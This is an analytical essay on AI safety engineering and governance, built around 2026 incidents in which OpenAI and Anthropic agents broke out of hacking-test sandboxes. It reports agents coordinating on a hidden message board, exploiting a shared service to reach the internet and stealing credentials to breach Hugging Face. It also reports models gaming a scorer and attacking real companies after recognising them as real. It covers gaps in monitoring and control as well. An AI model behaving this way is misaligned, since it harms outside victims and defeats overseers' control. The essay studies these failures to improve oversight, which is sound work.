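A guardrail on a mountain road stays in place and drivers can see where it ends, but neither is true of controls on AI. In a white paper on AI guardrails, announced in December 2024 (University of York, *New white paper*, 2024), John McDermid and colleagues argue that the word is misleading. The announcement describes the idea of guardrails as perhaps too simple and points to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk.

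Safety engineers' usual hierarchy of controls, applied to an AI agent that writes software, might look like this:

| Level | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Do not build the agent, or never connect it to outside systems |
| Substitute something safer | Use a less capable model that can still do the job |
| Engineering controls | Sandboxes, network limits, classifiers, automatic shutdown |
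| Administrative controls | Written policies for the agent, staff who review alerts |
| Protection for those exposed | Backups, and repairs to vulnerable software before anyone attacks it |

Calling all of these controls "guardrails" hides the differences between them. Refusal training is especially hard to classify because it is a technical measure that, like staff training, makes harmful actions less likely but not impossible. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The better wording reduced the attack rate thirtyfold, but disconnecting the computer from the internet would have prevented the attacks in the remaining two runs as well.

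*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts guardrails inside the model with simpler components outside it that engineers can check thoroughly. Such an external guard can work without analysing the inner workings of the system it protects. A guard can keep a reactor within safe limits using a few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow, and a guard for an AI agent could likewise limit the money it spends or the files it can delete. If the bank enforces a limit of $100, the agent cannot lose more than $100, however clever or badly behaved it is, but it could still buy the wrong thing.

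Even a simple guard depends on someone deciding to use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that later tests indicated the safeguards on the company's released models would have prevented its agents' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Limits on spending or network access cannot control some dangers. Instructions for making a pathogen, for example, are only text, and such limits cannot distinguish them from a biology lesson. For these dangers, a company has to rely on models and classifiers that classify text by its meaning, which can reduce the number of failures but cannot guarantee that there will be none.

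## The AI agent incidents of 2026, layer by layer

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems from environments that should have contained them, even though sandboxes and network limits ought to be the most dependable controls on an AI agent. Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the two companies.

| Incident | Automated controls | Practice that should have caught it | Who noticed, and when |
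|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Classifiers off, reasoning monitors not in use, sandbox defeated | Acting on earlier alerts | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | Classifiers and monitoring off, network block missing | Checking a partner's test environment | Anthropic, on 23–24 July |
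| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot, 20 September | Network limit defeated, automatic shutdown reportedly failed | Stopping the run soon after the alert | OpenAI's monitor, after about 15 minutes |

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack before it decides what safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model, not intended for release, that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others.

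Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Agents then used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found 14 sets of working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

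The scale is clearest in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

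The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Safety training restrained some of the agents. A few left the message board after writing that the activity was unethical. But METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in, although agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the same model, so their restraint was closer to one safeguard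 than to hundreds of separate ones.

### What OpenAI had switched off

Both reports confirm that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the classifiers that block hacking. Other safeguards were missing for different reasons:

| Safeguard | During the test | What OpenAI reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Off on purpose | They would have flagged the test itself as unsafe |
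| Instructions and software used in OpenAI's products | Not used | They can make attacks on out-of-scope systems over 100 times rarer |
| A second model that reviews risky commands | Not used | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning | Not used on these tests | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
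| Sandbox and network limits | On | Agents defeated them |
| Security monitoring of the network | On | It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, because they would have blocked the skill that the test measures. That reason does not apply to monitors, which read an agent's reasoning and alert staff but do not stop the agent from solving a task. OpenAI could therefore have used one without spoiling the results. The company already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding this way, as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, but it had not extended the monitors to these evaluations. Staff at Chernobyl had also disabled protections for a test, but the most useful safeguard missing at OpenAI had never been installed.

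The results in the right-hand column come from OpenAI's own checks after the incident. The company had also used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the claim about the monitors may be too favourable. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its investigation did not set out to assess the safeguards.

OpenAI wanted the sandbox controls that stayed on to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but both kinds of isolation depended on the same software service. Agents that found flaws in the service could get round both. An engineer using layer of protection analysis could not have counted the two kinds of isolation as separate layers.

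### Six weeks of warnings

Staff or monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission during training. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and realised the agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

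On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. But the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by early on 8 July.

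These warnings are easier to interpret in hindsight. A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, and staff who stopped the test at each one might never finish it. OpenAI did not report how many similar alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so it is hard to judge how much these stood out. Still, responders knew by 27 June that the agents had gone well beyond their tasks, and by 5 July that agents had taken over a shared service. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

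Waiting may also have made the model more dangerous. OpenAI was training its research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Training sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by tampering with the systems around them, and OpenAI later found that this behaviour had become more common over one of the training runs. Repairing the service on 5 July could not undo what the model had already learned.

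OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the breach. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to more unusual activity on its network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

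On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got in, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face about them. Willison (2026) observed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

No outsider has checked this account of what OpenAI's staff knew and did. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed seven questions with METR, none of which covered the safeguards or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR stated that the company had removed nothing important beyond what the report disclosed. METR had to rely heavily on Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the investigation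 objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's power to redact. The company's admissions about missed warnings are probably true, since they are embarrassing, but it may not have admitted everything.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of the runs. The models were doing hacking exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, a partner company. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

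Each incident involved a different model:

- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it continued the attack anyway.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had written early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
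- **An unreleased research model** broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses on released models, for much the same reason as OpenAI. The models still had their safety training, but this helped little for most of each run because they treated real targets as part of the exercise, whereas a network block would have worked however the models interpreted them.

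No such block existed, so the agents did not have to defeat one. Someone could have discovered this before the tests by trying to open an outside website from one of the machines, the equivalent of a proof test on a shutdown valve. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the connections, watched the logs in real time and read the transcripts more thoroughly.

Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incidents, which dated from April, although the evidence was in its records all along. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed either. Staff began looking on 23 July, halted all hacking evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next. They told Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July.

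Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, on 31 August the company also blamed two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

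A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports the revised explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the test. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an overlooked connection cannot have been the cause.

In response, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. The company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. The earliest incidents happened around that time, but nobody noticed the open connection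 at Irregular until July.

### The engineering reading

Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, called the Hugging Face breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this view, the incidents were engineering failures, and companies should respond with stronger sandboxes and with monitors on every test. Most of OpenAI's plan consists of measures like these.

The agents escaped through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, and a more safety-conscious staff would not have known about them either. Outright barriers would have helped whatever the company's culture, because an agent with no route to the internet could not have attacked Hugging Face.

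Some remedies involve better design as well as more equipment. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI had relied on an assessment of the model made at the start of the test. Because an agent can acquire new capabilities during a long task, he thought each change should trigger a fresh assessment of whether the task should continue. Software could carry out much of this reassessment.

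But "the safeties turned off" describes only some of what went wrong. OpenAI could not simply have turned the classifiers back on, because a hacking test with them running would not have measured much. The phrase fits the missing monitors better. OpenAI says they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did to an earlier alert. A security tool had alerted them on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

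Anthropic's incidents are also hard to reconcile with the engineering view. The remedy was a network block, an old and well-understood control. It was missing because each company misunderstood what the other had set up, and nobody checked.

### The organisational reading

Other commentators place more emphasis on decisions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance and warning signs that OpenAI missed. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure", in addition to the failures of alignment and infrastructure.

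The strongest evidence for this view is OpenAI's response on 20 July. Within about a day of the alert on its own network, it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off the sandboxes' outside connections and blocked their access to the software service, which it later removed. It could have taken the same steps on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of the service. Instead, they repaired the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration moved the helicopter route near Washington only after the collision there.

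OpenAI would have lost some testing time through such a decision, but responders could have made it without predicting the new flaw. They needed only to accept that agents which had broken one part of the sandbox might break another. They would have been more likely to accept this if the team that saw the message board in May had been able to warn the people in charge in July.

It is less clear that speed was to blame. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls voluntarily. That may well be true of the industry, but OpenAI's report mentions no deadline or commercial pressure behind the restart on 7 July. Both companies later paused work even though this set them back. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and moved staff to security and alignment. But the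 companies already knew about the incidents by then, as did the public in OpenAI's case, so these pauses cannot show how either company treats a warning before any harm has followed.

A limit agreed in advance might have made the decision easier. In July, Fortune reported that experts judging the models after the breach thought they may have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy called for a temporary pause in development. The staff who made the decisions in June and early July had no comparable rule for agents that broke out of a test. The company has since promised clearer triggers for escalating such behaviour and clearer authority to stop a run.

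Some delays are hard to explain as engineering failures. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company responsible learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, which lasted at least six weeks. The company already knew about the access during the second delay, which lasted at least ten days. It may have needed part of that time to investigate, but people, rather than a monitoring system, had to decide when to tell the government.

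The organisational view is weakest at explaining how the agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox. Even if staff had stopped the run in June, the undiscovered flaws would have remained for the next run. Good judgement would have prevented the breach only by leading to different engineering, such as a sandbox with no shared service. The two views are therefore less opposed than they sound. The agents escaped through engineering flaws, but earlier decisions had determined which controls were in place and how long the agents had to look for a way round them.

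### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI's August plan included both automated and organisational remedies, and an incident less than a month later tested them. The company had begun to require reasoning monitors on all tool-using training and evaluation of its more capable models. It also expected staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In June, the run had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Investigators of the Columbia accident had criticised NASA for doing the opposite.

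The monitoring worked far better than it had in the summer. A person reviewed the alert less than 20 minutes after the agent contacted the outside chatbot, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. If OpenAI classed the alert as severe, staff should have paused the run within about 50 minutes under the new rule.

The reported failure of the automatic shutdown is harder to assess because it comes from press coverage rather than a technical report like the one on Hugging Face. It is plausible, because OpenAI said in its August report that it was still working on automatic termination for cases where staff did not respond to an alert. If that was the mechanism that failed, it was only a few weeks old.

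If staff had tested the shutdown on a harmless run (a proof test), they might have found the fault before 20 September. But the failed shutdown does not explain the whole delay, because engineers could also stop the run by hand. They had more than two hours to do so after the review began, and eventually did.

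## How AI companies organise for safety, and who can check

OpenAI already had a written rule about pausing work after a severe alert when its training run went wrong on 20 September. Outsiders can read such a rule once the company publishes it, but it is much harder for them to find out who can overrule it and whether staff follow it.

### Rules the companies set themselves

OpenAI had announced another rule four days before that incident. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases involving another organisation, take longer. An employee who disagrees with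 a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI described six incidents when it published the procedure. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, and later made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. The earliest incident happened the previous October, and the public learned of it about 11 months later. The new deadlines would greatly shorten such delays, but they are tightest for the simplest cases, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would go on the slowest track.

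OpenAI has also stopped work several times. In August it paused some training of upcoming models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. After the September incident it paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models, and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved an Astra update planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

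These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, so they are better evidence of its priorities than a policy document. But OpenAI alone decided what to pause and when it was confident enough to resume.

Anthropic used to have a rule that removed some of this discretion. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it pledged to pause developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and risk reports, but if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

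That argument is reasonable for a company in a race. But a pledge that lapses when competitors are close behind offers little protection, because that is when managers are most tempted to carry on. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks in August, six months after dropping the pledge. This shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but without a promise, outsiders can't know in advance when it will.

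| Rule | What it provides for | Who can change or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident disclosure | Publication within 6 or 12 business days, later for larger cases | OpenAI's senior leadership |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Whatever the company decides at the time | OpenAI's management |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.0 | Published safety goals and risk reports | Anthropic |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor at six companies | The companies, since nobody can enforce it |
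| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with state officials | A committee of directors can halt a model's release | The committee, with state officials watching |

The last rule has the most legal weight. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it satisfied the attorneys general of California and Delaware partly by giving more power to its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors at the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power would have helped little in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

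OpenAI is developing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of offshore oil platforms in British waters cannot start work until the regulator accepts their safety case. OpenAI does not need an American regulator to accept its safety cases, so it can both write the argument and decide whether it is convincing.

### The dispute over culture

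David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, including Astra's. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He described a company that sprints from one launch to the next. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he thought its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arose.

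Robinson wanted AI companies to use the safety expertise of other fields and to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with redundancy and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Before anyone builds more capable models, he also wanted new science to ensure that they would behave safely when nobody is watching. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Robinson's essay at length.

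OpenAI has thousands of employees, so Robinson may not have met the right ones. But he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If OpenAI did employ such specialists, they probably had little influence on that policy. Boeing's human factors specialists had lost influence in a similar way.

The company replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its real-time monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary. These measures address the criticism that it was reckless better than the criticism that it lacked expertise.

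Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, agreed with much of the criticism. He called its core claim, that professional safety engineering had not taken enough root in AI, "substantial and correct". He thought practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Robinson also described the need for stronger practices as new. Mowshowitz disagreed with both of them that the need was new, arguing that a company has to prepare for dangerous models before it builds them.

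Much of the argument concerned iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. Robinson wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, regretted helping spread the idea. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the practice as a massive success. He argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned that through iterative deployment.

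Aviation partly supports roon's view, because many of its rules came from investigating accidents. But learning from accidents works only if each one is small enough to recover from and someone removes its cause before the next. Brundage also distinguished releasing a product to discover unknown flaws, which may teach the company something, from releasing one with known flaws, which mainly lets the company ship sooner.

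Iterative deployment doesn't explain the Hugging Face breach very well. OpenAI was running an internal test, and it never meant to release one of the two models involved, so a slower release schedule might have changed nothing. Robinson's call for redundancy and planning is more relevant, because it also applies to work the public never sees.

Mowshowitz thought that even the culture Robinson wanted would not be enough. He argued that good engineering habits can prevent ordinary failures, but not those of an AI system much smarter than the people supervising it. Robinson partly agreed. He told a New York Times podcast that alignment was a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it.

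Researchers had argued before about the value of ordinary safety engineering for AI. In 2022, Achiam complained that almost nobody in alignment wanted to write detailed specifications of how an AI system should behave in each use and how much error was acceptable. The forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* defends these researchers and calls such specifications a waste of their time. It finds some truth in Achiam's view, but as a criticism of OpenAI and the other companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

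Established practices could have caught much of what went wrong in 2026. Finding out that a test machine has an open internet connection, for example, does not require a science of alignment. Mowshowitz's objection is stronger for more capable systems, but it does not make culture irrelevant. Nuclear plant operators are not supposed to start a reactor they cannot show to be safe. A company with the culture Robinson describes would likewise treat the missing science as a reason not to build the next model yet, which is close to what Mowshowitz wants.

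Mowshowitz also considered Anthropic's safety culture much stronger than OpenAI's, though still inadequate. He based this largely on conversations with employees, who may not be typical. A more safety-conscious staff did not ensure that anyone checked the network before Anthropic's models broke into three organisations.

### Three dismissals

In the same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Mint reports the reason as policy violations involving sensitive information. The three gave their own account in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny having worked with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

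- **Korbak** was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He had tried to follow the company's policies on sharing information, which it was still writing at the time.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' behaviour possible to monitor. He had removed sensitive details from what he shared, checked with his managers, and understood that senior leaders supported the work.
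- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information about less monitorable model designs to a news outlet. An outsider cannot settle the dispute from their letter and the short explanation attributed to OpenAI.

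The dismissals could affect safety even if OpenAI was right. One of the three had been METR's main contact for the only outside investigation of the company's worst incident, and the letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably share less. NASA's aviation reporting system addresses this uncertainty by stating beforehand which reports lose protection. The three researchers asked OpenAI for a similarly clear account of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

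California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees who report a serious danger if they report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with it. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients.

### California's lawsuit

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". As ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he also alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state still has to prove these claims. OpenAI had told Robinson in its October reply that it pauses or holds back models when it needs to slow down, which contradicts the allegation about its priorities.

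A lawsuit can expose evidence that outsiders would not normally see. The state can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, and either could show what responders knew when they restarted the tests on 7 July. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has pointed to liability as a check on AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he dismissed calls to slow the whole industry as a "distraction", but thought laboratories running unsafe experiments should shut down.

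Liability can also discourage reporting. If prosecutors count voluntarily disclosed incidents against a company, its lawyers may advise it to disclose fewer. The number of reported incidents would then fall without safety improving. The FAA avoids much of this problem in aviation by promising leniency for prompt reports, but AI companies have no comparable arrangement with a regulator.

### Grading companies from outside

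The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades. Its staff collect evidence on more than 30 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then awards the grades. The July 2025 edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D. Two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, failed. The best overall grade in the next edition, in December 2025, was still a C+.

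Most of the evidence comes from published documents, and some of the rest comes from companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had commissioned outside testing before releasing its o3 model, and named METR, Apollo Research and government institutes among the testers. Readers could check some of this against the testers' own reports, but they could not check an answer about how managers treat an employee who asks to delay a release.

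The two companies with the highest grades in 2025 were also the two whose agents broke into other organisations in 2026. The break-ins do not make the grades wrong, because those companies had some of the most capable agents and disclosed more than most. But because the index relies on disclosure, it partly measures how much a company discloses. It can show that a company has no whistleblowing policy, but it is much less useful for judging whether an existing policy works.

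### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers have worked with AI companies for years, but usually only for a short time before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a newsletter article that collects dates from safety reports, lists about a week for METR's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 and eight days for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 in 2026. Companies have also had a say in what testers publish. METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

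An embedded assessor, by contrast, works inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar commitment. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Main limit |
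|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people | OpenAI must approve staff for substantive conversations |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Covers a single training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
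| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second, broader assessment of its monitors by METR.

Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement. They matter because readers who know what the assessors could not examine can give less weight to a reassuring report.

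Critics replied that this was far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

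Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessment team. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The three dismissed researchers regarded the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

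OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee who can read everything could leak designs or security weaknesses. These are good reasons to control what information leaves the company, but weaker reasons to choose whom the assessors may talk to.

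Access to internal messages matters because few people may know about a problem. Suppose five of a company's 500 technical staff know that agents are misusing an internal service. If assessors interview 20 people at random, they have about a 19 percent chance of meeting at least one of the five. They would need about 65 interviews for an even chance. A search of internal messages might find the problem in an afternoon. If the company chose the 20 people and left out the five, asking the others more questions would not help.

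OpenAI had this kind of problem in the summer of 2026, when one team had seen the agents' message board but the people leading the response in July had not heard of it.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a point, which is a useful safeguard, but readers still would not learn what the point was.

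The pilot mostly examines models and tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from late November, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but observed that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could check compliance with some rules fairly easily, for example by listing every severe alert in a month and measuring how long staff took to pause the work. The expert panel on Boeing needed surveys, interviews and company documents to discover that some of the new reporting lines existed only on paper.

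### What an audit would need

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper. They define an audit as a rigorous check by outsiders who use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and assess its practices against agreed standards. They argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because some details are properly confidential and others need an expert to interpret them.

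Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the next level up for the most advanced developers, with the top two as longer-term goals. OpenAI's pilot is closer to the lowest level than the highest, because most of the work covers weeks or months and the company controls much of the evidence.

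The levels help readers judge how much to rely on an audit. Without them, a company could call either a week of testing or a year of unrestricted access an "independent assessment". Brundage now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, so he has a stake in the idea, but experience elsewhere supports his concern about weak audits.

An experiment in India shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories in Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit. The factories in this group also reduced their pollution.

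The researchers made several changes at once, so they could not tell which mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether an AI company's staff feel free to stop a training run. But the auditors who had produced misleading figures were trained professionals using standard instruments, and many became more accurate when the firms they audited no longer hired them. A regulator could apply the same idea to AI by choosing assessors from an approved pool and charging the companies for their work.

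### Regulating how a company manages risk

Governments can regulate a hazard by requiring a particular device, such as a sprinkler, or by setting a limit on harm, such as a maximum level of pollution. They can also require a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, carry it out and keep checking that it works. Lawyers call this management-based regulation.

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation for AI. They argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too quickly, for a regulator to set fixed barriers in advance. A leash lets a dog explore while its owner keeps control. Similarly, a company could choose its own safeguards, provided that people inside and outside it keep watching the results.

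The case for management rules is stronger for frontier AI than for most technologies. A regulator who specified a sandbox design in 2025 might have required one that Astra could break out of in 2026. Nobody can measure the annual probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, which makes a limit on harm hard to apply. The companies know more about their own systems than any official does, and a management rule makes them use that knowledge.

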